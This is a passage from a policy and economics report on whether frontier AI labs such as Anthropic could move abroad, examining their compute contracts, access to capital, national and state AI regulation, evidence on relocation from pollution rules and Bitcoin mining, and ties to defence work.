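| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, promised in November 2025 | None known | $44.9 billion |

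Anthropic owes these minimums even if it uses less capacity than planned. Zinner says it can end the contracts, which run until 2033 or 2036, only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. But Sean adds that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. If Anthropic moved abroad and the US government ordered the three companies to stop serving it, the payments would probably stop, along with the compute and the remaining financing. Without such an order, the contracts would still bind Anthropic wherever it moved, so they tie it to three American suppliers but not strictly to the United States.

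These partners would have little say in a decision to move. Anthropic's shares for "strategic business partners" carry no votes, and a company owned by its seven founders has 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Google and Amazon have also agreed to own no more than 14.99% and 12% of Anthropic, though each can waive its own limit.

Debt is harder to move because lenders want something they can seize, usually a data centre, its chips or the rent a lab has promised to pay for them. Anthropic has begun leasing data centres that other companies will build and run, at a total rent of $125.2 billion over five years. The chip designer Broadcom could provide up to $42 billion of financing. By the time a lab wanted to leave, most of this money would already be in buildings and machines. The lab could keep using them remotely, but it would still owe the rent, and lenders in its new country would want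 new assets as security.

Forlini puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Neither total shows how much the company would have to pay if it changed its plans. For example, Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, but from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

A lab that moved would keep most of its revenue. A bank in Frankfurt buys Claude over the internet and has little reason to care where Anthropic's headquarters are, provided Anthropic may still sell to it and has the compute to serve it. Revenue also makes a lab less dependent on investors, and a lab that can cover its costs from revenue doesn't have to persuade anyone to fund a move. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025, but 55% of it a year later.

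Public listing gives a lab access to far more investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Companies based outside the United States can also list there, as the British chip designer Arm did in 2023 while keeping its headquarters in Cambridge. A listed lab could therefore move abroad and keep its listing, though its shareholders could sell as soon as it announced the move.

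### What national investment totals measure

The most widely used figures for AI investment by country cover private investment, mainly venture capital and similar funding for companies that have raised at least $1.5 million. Stanford HAI reports these totals for 2025:

| Place | Private AI investment, 2025 | Growth since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | 160% |
| Europe | $20.9 billion | 7% |
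| China | $12.4 billion | 32% |

The United States received 83% of the world total, 23 times as much as China and nearly 14 times as much as Europe. Britain came third among individual countries with $5.9 billion. The gap between the United States and China has widened quickly. Over the period since 2013, American companies attracted less than six times as much as Chinese ones.

A few very large deals account for much of the American lead. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in March 2025 was almost twice Europe's total for the year. If OpenAI had been a British company, the round would have lifted Britain to second place, with about $46 billion. The totals are based on where the funded company is, regardless of where its investors live, so they are a better guide to where the leading labs already are than to which countries have money to invest.

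Private investment figures also leave out state funding, which is especially large in China. Local and national governments run "guidance funds", which aim to make a profit while supporting industries the state favours. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Even if all of that had arrived since 2013 and none of it overlapped with the private figures, China's total since then would be about $316 billion, compared with $757 billion for the United States. State funding therefore narrows the gap considerably but doesn't close it. In March 2025, China also announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies.

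Large companies' own spending is probably a bigger omission. Our World in Data notes that the figures exclude publicly traded companies, so they leave out Google's capital spending of up to $205 billion in 2026 and all of Alibaba's, although both companies build frontier models. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That averages almost $18 billion a year, more than all the private AI investment recorded for China in 2025. The 23-to-1 ratio therefore fairly describes AI start-up funding, but it greatly exaggerates the difference in what the two countries spend on AI.

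### How far investors will follow a lab

Investors already put large sums into labs in other countries. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, and Japan's SoftBank are partners in Stargate, the project to spend up to $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI in the United States. MGX also bought shares in OpenAI in 2024. The Qatar Investment Authority invested in Anthropic in 2025, and GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026.

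In a memo to staff that *Wired* published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he thought the Gulf states had $100 billion or more to invest and that the money would help Anthropic stay at the frontier. But he wanted purely financial investment and still opposed putting large training sites in the region. Anthropic later followed that plan, taking money from Qatar while keeping its research in San Francisco.

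Foreign investors also fund labs in Europe. The American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led a funding round for Mistral in late 2023, and the Dutch company ASML invested €1.3 billion in it in 2025. DeepMind raised some of its first money from Founders Fund, a venture firm in San Francisco, without leaving London. Google bought DeepMind a few years later, so foreign capital can also lead to foreign control. American venture investors often ask a foreign start-up to create an American parent company before they invest, which moves its legal address but not its staff.

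Distance matters most when a company is young. Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend (2016), in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, found that when new airline routes shortened the journey between venture capitalists and companies they had already funded, those companies produced more patents and became more likely to go public or be acquired, apparently because their investors visited more often. An investor who expects to visit every month therefore has good reason to prefer a company nearby. A sovereign fund buying a small stake in Anthropic has much less reason, since it relies on audited accounts and has no part in running the company.

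The size of the American stock market is a stronger reason to stay close to the United States. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June 2026. Its listing was one of two within six months that together raised over $156 billion, more than seven times Europe's private AI investment in all of 2025. Before 2026, no company had listed on an American exchange at a value above $1 trillion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). OpenAI may follow in 2027, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

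The buyers of Anthropic's IPO shares didn't all have to be American. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 22 banks that arranged the sale, and twelve of them have their headquarters in Canada, Europe, Japan or Australia. Anthropic also reserved up to 20% of the shares for individual investors, and *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) describes the strong demand. A foreign lab could sell to most of the same investors through Nasdaq. It would lose the funds that track the S&P 500, which are worth trillions of dollars, because that index includes only companies its compilers class as American.

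Labs' dependence on hyperscalers is the best evidence that they can't raise their money just anywhere. A sovereign fund in Norway or Qatar could replace Amazon's $15 billion of further financing, but it couldn't supply the data centres that come with it. The lab would still have to spend the fund's cash with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

### Hong Kong listings and the revenue gap

Two Chinese labs went public before Anthropic did. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026), and MiniMax, a Shanghai lab, listed the same week. Foreigners can buy shares in Hong Kong, so the two labs gained access to foreign money without leaving China. But each raised only around $600 million, less than a hundredth of what Anthropic raised in November.

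Part of the difference comes from revenue. The Chinese figures below are from *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026), a report in *Beijing Business Today* (北京商报). Zhipu's figures are converted at 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Lab | Revenue, first half of 2025 | Revenue, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1,160 million | $16,290 million |
| Zhipu | about $28 million | about $142 million |
| MiniMax | $30 million | $117 million |

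Anthropic's revenue was about 20 times that of the two Chinese labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, combined in the first half of 2025, and 63 times a year later. The gap has probably narrowed since. *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026), from the business news outlet Caixin, puts Zhipu's annualised revenue at $1.6 billion in August. That is about $133 million a month, nearly as much as in the first half of the year. MiniMax reported annualised revenue of more than $800 million. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion amounts to $67 billion a year, roughly 28 times the two combined. Annualised figures are less reliable than half-year accounts, because one good month may not be repeated.

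Zhipu and MiniMax are also not China's highest-earning AI companies, as the analyst Wang Chao told *Beijing Business Today*. Epoch AI's broader comparison, in which six Chinese firms earned about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, is a better guide to how the two countries compare.

The Chinese labs depend more on investors because they are still losing money. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu's adjusted loss was about twice its revenue and MiniMax's two and a half times. Investors can also be quick to sell. MiniMax's shares fell 18% on the day in July when some early shareholders were first allowed to sell, and further restrictions on both companies' shares end in January 2027, according to *MiniMax与智谱上半年财报对比* (2026) from the technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

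MiniMax earns 61% of its revenue outside China, which shows that a lab can reach foreign customers from its home country. Beijing's proposed export controls on AI technology would probably not affect most of that income, because they wouldn't cover access through websites and apps, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains.

### How governments attach conditions to investment

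Both governments screen investment in AI, and whether a deal goes ahead can depend on the nationality of the investor and the lab. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of government departments, can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American company. Since 2020 it has also been able to review many smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, if the investor gets a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a say in important decisions. CFIUS can set conditions, and the president can block a deal or order the investor to sell.

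These rules encourage foreign funds to buy shares without such rights, which makes a review less likely. Even so, Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the US government had forced a venture fund belonging to Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, to sell its stake in Rain, a Californian start-up designing AI chips. A Gulf investor can therefore help pay for an American lab but would find it hard to gain enough influence to move it to the Gulf.

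The United States also restricts outbound investment. Under Treasury rules in force since January 2025, Americans may not invest in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and must report investments in companies with models above 10²³. The rules cover companies in Hong Kong and Macau, but exempt ordinary purchases of publicly traded shares. An American fund barred from investing privately in a Chinese frontier lab may therefore be able to buy its shares once the lab has listed in Hong Kong. Congress put a broader version of the rules into law in December 2025, which gives the Treasury a basis for tightening them.

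Since 2021, China's government has reviewed foreign investments that would give an outsider control of an important information technology business. China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026) describes newer rules that also let officials review investment leaving the country. Because these rules cover technical training and sending experts abroad, a Chinese company can't easily get around them by investing in a foreign branch and moving its know-how there through its staff.

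A Chinese start-up that moves abroad may still need Beijing's consent to sell itself to an American buyer. Manus, which makes AI agents, started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it, but China blocked the sale. Investors in the next Chinese start-up to move abroad will have to allow for the risk of a blocked sale, which will make its shares worth less.

An American lab that moved to Britain or Canada could keep its American shareholders and look for more, because the American ban on investing in Chinese AI would not apply to it. It would still face some screening, because Britain and Canada also review foreign investment on security grounds, and Britain's rules specifically include AI.

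### How much capital depends on place

The amount investors will put into one company varies greatly by location. Anthropic raised more in a single share sale than all the AI start-ups in Europe and China together raised from private investors in 2025. A lab limited to local money would lose a great deal by leaving the United States, but very few labs are limited in this way. American investors fund companies in Paris and London, and foreign companies can list in New York.

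Capital is therefore the easiest of a lab's inputs to use from abroad. A lab that moved to a friendly country could keep its cash, its shareholders and most of its paying customers. Raising new money would be harder if investors thought the lab might lose access to chips or American customers by moving, but their main worry would then be compute or regulation.

A lab that only needed new investors would take months to replace them, since large funding rounds often close within that time. Replacing a hyperscaler would take years, but most of that delay counts as a compute constraint because it comes from building new data centres.

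Governments can restrict a lab's access to capital, but how much a lab would lose by moving depends on where it goes. A lab moving from San Francisco to Beijing would immediately lose access to most private American investment. One moving to London would lose very little under today's rules, but that would change if the US government extended its restrictions on investing in Chinese AI to labs that had left the United States.

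## Regulation: whether stricter rules drive labs abroad

A lab may stay in a country for the compute, talent and capital available there, but it may also leave to avoid regulations it dislikes.

Moving abroad helps a lab avoid development-based rules, which apply where it trains its models, but not market-based rules, which apply where its customers are. Most rules now covering frontier AI are market-based or close to it.

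### Which rules follow a lab

| Rule | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 | Could a lab escape by moving its work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Offering a model in the EU | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Only if it also stops selling there |
| California's SB 53 | Having trained a frontier model, wherever that happened | In force since 1 January 2026 | Probably not, while it does business in California |
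| New York's RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a model in New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Only if it also leaves the New York market |
| China's generative AI measures | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | In force since August 2023 | Only if it gives up the Chinese public |
| White House Accord | Signing it | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 | It creates no legal duty to escape |

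Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the law to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A lab with all its researchers in Paris therefore has the same duties as a lab with none in Europe, if both offer such models in the EU.

Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), European officials can already demand access to newer models for testing, ask for a model's withdrawal in serious cases, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned revenue all year at its third-quarter 2026 rate, 3% would be about $2 billion, and moving its headquarters wouldn't reduce that amount.

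Copyright may be an exception. The Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but copyright law normally applies only to copying done within its own territory. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold consider it an open question in *AI regulation* whether EU copyright law covers training done elsewhere. That uncertainty gives labs a reason to train outside the EU, though not to move their staff or headquarters.

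California's law is harder to classify. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes its main duties as publishing safety frameworks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law applies to whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. Some duties concern development itself, since the frameworks must cover subjects such as the security of unreleased weights and the risks of a lab's internal use of its models (Mayer Brown, 2025). But the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law has no wording about activity within California. A lab that moved its researchers to Texas and kept its Californian customers would probably still have to comply. A law limited to training done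 inside the state would miss a great deal of training, since OpenAI already uses data centres in Texas and Anthropic uses one in Indiana.

New York's RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", so selling a model to New Yorkers is enough to bring it under the law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this wording may protect the law from challenges under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops American states from unduly burdening interstate trade. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

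China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require companies to complete a security assessment and file with regulators before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Regulators look at the training data as well as the service's answers. The measures exempt companies that build AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a Shanghai lab that sells only abroad doesn't have to file.

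The White House Accord has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. The White House has since set deadlines, and *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards due a month later. A company could abandon the accord without moving abroad, though it would risk angering a government that controls chip exports.

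American AI rules are becoming stricter, mostly at the state level. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent AI auditors, which the software industry's trade association opposed and OpenAI supported (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Later that month he ordered agencies to write new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

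Federal law could replace much of this. A House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override them, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. As of late September, Congress was unlikely to pass either draft before the November elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). A federal power to block models would be much stricter than anything in force today. But if it covered only models released in the United States, a lab would gain nothing by moving abroad unless it also gave up its American customers.

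### A game of complying, evading and leaving

Legal scholars Lancieri and Bechtold and computer scientist Edelson describe regulation as a game with three steps. First, a government regulates conduct inside its borders. Companies then comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still selling to the original country. Finally, the government decides whether to tolerate the evasion or extend its rules to conduct abroad.

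Google successfully evaded European copyright law with Google Books by scanning the books in the United States, where copyright law has a broad fair-use defence, and showing the results to readers in Europe. European law did not cover the scanning because it happened elsewhere. An AI lab that trained its models in one country and sold them in another would be doing much the same thing.

Governments can close gaps in their laws' reach abroad. In 2016 an American appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe to the FBI. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to turn over data under a warrant, wherever they store it. Competition authorities likewise began prosecuting price-fixing agreements made abroad that raised prices at home.

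Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond. A lab would gain by moving only if

*S* × *T* > *M*

where *S* is what it saves each year by escaping the rule, *T* is how many years the escape lasts and *M* is the cost of moving.

Suppose an American rule on training made OpenAI rebuild its 1.9 gigawatts of compute abroad and lose a year. In the Carnegie data-centre model, a year's delay costs $543 million per 100 megawatts, so *M*, the cost of moving, would be at least $10 billion. Congress took about 20 months to close the legal gap in the Microsoft case. If moving let OpenAI avoid the rule for two years, the rule would have to cost it more than $5 billion a year before moving paid off, even without counting the harm from falling behind competitors. By comparison, the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

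Governments find it harder to regulate companies when other countries compete to host them. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light rules, and the jobs and exports they brought gave it a reason to keep the rules light. In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold suggest that the Trump administration's deregulation may similarly invite companies to move operations to the United States. Labs already based there would have trouble finding a laxer country that also had enough chips, researchers and electricity.

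The game includes no numerical estimates of its own, and in it, digital products are cheap to move. A finished model is cheap to move because it is a file, but the data centres that train it are not. The article predicted that data would replace compute as the main bottleneck in AI. If compute remains scarce, as the electricity shortage suggests, evading regulation will be harder than the game implies.

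### What labs threatened and what they did

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. OpenAI did little development in Europe at the time, so this was a threat to withdraw a product rather than move a lab. Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company announced an office in Dublin that September, and in July 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the Act.

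The threats in California were closer to relocation. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and imposed duties on the operators of computing clusters. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that it would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator also campaigned against it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that it applied to companies doing business in California, so leaving the state would not exempt them. Anthropic judged that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

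No major lab left California after SB 53 took effect, and Google moved the leadership of its AI work there eight months later. This is a weak test of the threats to leave, because SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047 and mostly requires what the leading labs already did. Still, the outcome shows that a state can begin to regulate frontier labs without losing them.

In May 2020, Elon Musk threatened to move Tesla's headquarters out of California because of a county's pandemic restrictions, and he moved it to Texas in 2021. In 2023, the company opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto, California. Tesla had moved its legal and administrative home but continued to hire engineers where they lived.

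Labs withhold products far more readily than they move development. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after the privacy regulator objected, then restored it about four weeks later with new privacy notices and age checks. Anthropic launched its Claude chatbot in the EU ten months after launching it in Britain and the United States. Apple and Meta held back AI models from Europe in 2024, and Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Withholding a product costs some revenue, but a company can do it or reverse it in a day.

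Google stopped running its censored Chinese search engine in 2010, but it kept engineers in the country and opened an AI research centre in Beijing in 2017. A government should therefore not assume that a lab that withdraws a product will also move its researchers.

### Whether polluting factories moved to laxer countries

Economists have better data on whether regulation drives polluting factories abroad than on whether it drives AI labs abroad. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) compared changes in pollution-control spending in 130 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986 with changes in those industries' trade with Canada and Mexico. Net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. In the 20 hardest-hit industries, the extra imports that Levinson and Taylor attributed to regulation equalled more than half of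 the total growth in trade.

Stricter air pollution rules in the United States led companies that already operated abroad to expand there, but only moderately. The Clean Air Act sets tighter rules for factories in counties with dirty air, which let Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, compare multinationals that faced different degrees of regulation between 1966 and 1999. The rules led the regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. The most heavily regulated companies did not favour developing countries, where one would expect the weakest rules.

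*Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre et al., 2022) tracked the emissions of 1,122 multinationals by region from 2007 to 2014. The 261 that had to buy or hold permits under the EU's carbon market did not shift emissions out of Europe. Carbon prices were low for much of that period and many factories received free permits, so the result is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a much stricter policy.

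Together, the studies suggest that costly rules push some new production abroad but seldom make a company leave. This may understate the risk for AI in one respect, because pollution control is usually a small part of a factory's costs, while a rule that delayed a training run by six months could make a lab lose its place at the frontier.

Another difference works in the opposite direction. A steelmaker could avoid American clean-air rules by moving to Mexico and still sell in the United States, but an AI lab that leaves the EU still has to meet the AI Act to sell there. The pollution studies are therefore a reasonable guide to development-based rules but probably overstate how much market-based rules would encourage labs to move.

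### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add transactions to the currency's public record, and the network pays the winners. In May and June 2021 China's government ordered the country's miners to shut down, and in September confirmed a complete ban. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share of the network's computing power by locating the internet addresses of miners in several large groups.

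| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |

The August column exaggerates the migration, though people often cite these figures as evidence that computing can change countries in a few months. Removing China's 46% from the total raises the American share from 17% to about 31% even if nobody installs a machine, so only the last few points of the American gain by August had to come from new or relocated equipment. By January 2022 the network had regained its earlier size, so the American share of 38% that month reflected a real expansion, some of it from machines that American companies had ordered before the ban.

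The fall to zero in China's recorded share of Bitcoin mining was also misleading, because many miners had hidden their location or were operating in secret. By January, a fifth of the network was visibly in China again. Kazakhstan ran short of electricity and began cutting miners off, which shows that a country that welcomes an industry can start restricting it within months.

Cryptocurrency mining is about as easy to move as computing can be. The machines work almost independently, so a miner can ship them in containers to anywhere with cheap electricity. Mining also needs few skilled staff, and the network pays the same everywhere. A frontier lab needs hundreds of megawatts at one site, fast connections between its chips and researchers who are willing to move. China also wanted the miners to leave, whereas the US government would probably try to keep a leading lab. The speed at which miners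 relocated after China's ban is therefore close to an upper limit on how quickly frontier development could move.

### Whether strict rules cost a country its lead

Regulation can shrink a country's lead even if no lab moves abroad. If a rule slows domestic labs but not foreign ones, the foreign labs catch up. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* points out that the result also depends on how much foreign labs learn from American research. Some rules, such as limits on publishing research or sharing model weights, could even widen the American lead because they would probably slow foreign labs more than American ones.

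Investment may also shift abroad without any company moving. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared start-up funding in the EU and the United States around May 2018, when Europe's data protection law took effect. Relative to the United States, the number of deals per week in the EU fell by about 18%, and the money raised per deal fell by about 40%. The law also applies to foreign companies with European customers, but a young European company usually sells at home first, so it has to comply sooner. The study covers only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see the law's effects. It still suggests that a rule covering every company that sells in a market can discourage new labs there, even though it gives established labs no reason to leave.

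Other evidence suggests that companies care about predictability as well as strictness. Meta complained that European rules were unpredictable, and the trade association that opposed California's audit laws objected to standards that vary from place to place. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. A clear rule lets a lab plan a data centre or a release years ahead, but a government with few written rules may act suddenly. The United States did so in June 2026, when it cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, and Austria has already made Anthropic an offer.

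Europe has not made full use of this advantage. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act only two years after its adoption. The law postponed the main rules for high-risk uses, such as in hiring, to December 2027, and those for AI built into certain regulated products to August 2028. Companies that had prepared for the earlier dates may reasonably wonder whether the new dates will change too.

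Today's rules seem to pose little risk to the American lead. They mostly formalise existing practice, and the United States has far more compute and capital than any country a lab might move to. This assessment does not extend to a long mandatory pause on training, and neither the pollution studies nor the record of past threats shows how labs would respond to one.

### International agreements as a limit on moving

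A lab can't escape a rule by moving if the next country has the same rule. Rules are already converging somewhat without a treaty. CSIS compared six American state bills, including SB 1047, with the EU's code of practice and two sets of voluntary standards. All of them have developers assess a model's risks, reduce them, and write and publish a safety framework. CSIS attributes the similarity to the same companies, academics and campaigners being involved in all of them.

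The rules still differ in whom they cover. The EU puts its strictest duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's threshold is 10²⁶. In May 2026, Epoch AI's list had about eighteen models above the European threshold and three above the Californian one. But both laws depend to some extent on where a model is sold, so the difference gives a lab more reason to stay out of the European market than to avoid developing models in Europe.

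*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and verify the cap by tracking AI chips. Because the cap would restrict development itself, labs would have a strong incentive to move to a country outside the coalition. The agreement could still work because so few companies make the chips. If members refused to supply non-members, a lab that moved would have few chips to train on.

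The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used a similar method to protect the ozone layer. Its members banned imports of the damaging chemicals from countries that had not joined, so a manufacturer could not move to one of those countries and sell back to members. However, the chemicals could be replaced, and no government thought its military power depended on making them.

Lancieri and colleagues think broad agreement on AI is unlikely, because it would require a consensus that AI endangers humanity in the way nuclear weapons do. They expect small groups of friendly countries to align their rules instead. Even a small group could make a rule hard to escape. If the United States, Canada, Britain and the EU shared a rule on training, a lab avoiding it would have to do without most of the places where it can now find researchers and chips.

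### What a lab could escape by moving

The cost of complying varies between countries, but a lab can avoid little of it by moving. The largest known penalties, those in the EU, apply to labs that sell there, wherever they are based. No major jurisdiction yet puts strict limits on training itself, so labs have little reason to move training abroad to escape regulation.

Labs can train models remotely, so a rule that applies to models developed in a country would tend to move training runs abroad before it moved companies, unless it also covered anyone who directed the training from within the country.

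If a lab moves abroad for lighter rules, the host country could tighten them before the move is complete. A new data centre takes two or three years to plan, build and fill, while California went from vetoing one frontier AI bill to enacting another in a year.

Governments with large markets can also impose their rules on a lab that has moved abroad. The United States is in the best position to do this, because a frontier lab that gave up American customers would lose much of the revenue that pays for its next model.

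## Defence spending: whether military money ties labs to a country

A lab that moved abroad might lose the US military as a customer. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys AI from several leading labs, but it spends far too little with them for the income to keep them in the country. Defence work is more likely to keep a lab there by giving it access to secrets and to people in power.

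### How defence work could fix a lab's location

Armed forces pay for technology by funding research and by buying products (procurement). Both can favour domestic companies, because a ministry that depends on a technology in wartime wants the supplier within reach.

Classified work ties labs to a country most strictly. In the United States, normally only citizens can get a security clearance, the official permission to see secret information. A foreigner with rare expertise can receive limited access, but not to top-secret material. The company also needs a clearance, and to get one it must be established under American law and have its premises on American territory. If foreigners own or control the company, it must also accept safeguards, such as a board of American citizens who keep secrets from the parent company.

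These rules tie only some of a lab's staff to the United States. About two-thirds of the NeurIPS authors working in America earned their first degree abroad. Some have since become citizens, but many probably couldn't get a security clearance, so a lab has to keep its classified work in a separate team. That team would have to stay if the lab moved, but most of the researchers building the next model could leave because they don't work with government secrets.

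A foreign headquarters doesn't rule out secret work either. The British arms company BAE Systems makes more than 40% of its sales in the United States, through a subsidiary that American citizens run under a special agreement with the US government. A lab that moved to London could try the same arrangement. But BAE spent decades building its American business, and the US government might be less accommodating to a company that had just left.

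In return, a lab gets information it can't buy. In 2024, for example, Anthropic began letting the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, test whether Claude revealed dangerous nuclear knowledge. Anthropic couldn't check this alone, because much of what a tester needs to know is classified.

The last channel is political protection. Officials may be more willing to grant an export licence or a grid connection to a lab the armed forces rely on. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) expects governments to come under pressure to relax rules for such companies, or even to bail them out. The companies may in turn be pressed to serve their government's foreign policy. China makes this exchange explicit in its doctrine of "civil–military fusion", under which it expects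 private companies to help modernise the armed forces. Chinese labs therefore have much less choice about whether to have defence ties.

### What the contracts are worth

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The news site The Intercept later sued the government for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, which Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The labs agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from combat and intelligence to logistics.

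| Income or spending | Amount | $200 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on compute, second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | 3.6% |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | 1.2% |
| Google's capital spending, 2026 | up to $205 billion | 0.1% |

Even these small shares overstate the contracts' importance. The $200 million is a maximum, and Anthropic's contract was to run for two years, while two of the amounts compared with that figure cover a single quarter. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earned $200 million in a little over a day.

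Defence work brings in more for the hyperscalers. Chatham House cites an estimate that the Pentagon signed contracts worth $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022, or almost $11 billion a year. That is still small compared with the $300 billion or more that the biggest of them spent on AI infrastructure in 2025.

Procurement therefore matters to a frontier lab mainly for the relationship it builds with the state. All four of the 2025 contracts include a clause on two-way information sharing, and Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Biddle, describes the labs' engineers as working "in lockstep" with the department. A lab with such a contract learns what the armed forces want and can influence how they use AI. It may also hear early about policies that affect it. These benefits do not appear in its revenue, and the relationship would be hard to maintain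 from another country.

### What earlier defence research did to private research

Today's contracts are small, but defence money has shaped whole industries before. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) asked whether public research money leads companies to spend more of their own money on research or replaces what they would have spent anyway. They used data on industries in many OECD countries (mostly rich economies) and on individual French firms.

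Governments may fund industries that are about to grow, so simply comparing industries' defence funding with their private research would mislead. Moretti and colleagues therefore predicted each industry's defence funding from changes in the country's total defence research budget, which depend largely on wars and politics rather than on any one industry's prospects. When that budget rises, aerospace gains far more than food processing. The researchers found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries, so some of the benefit crossed borders.

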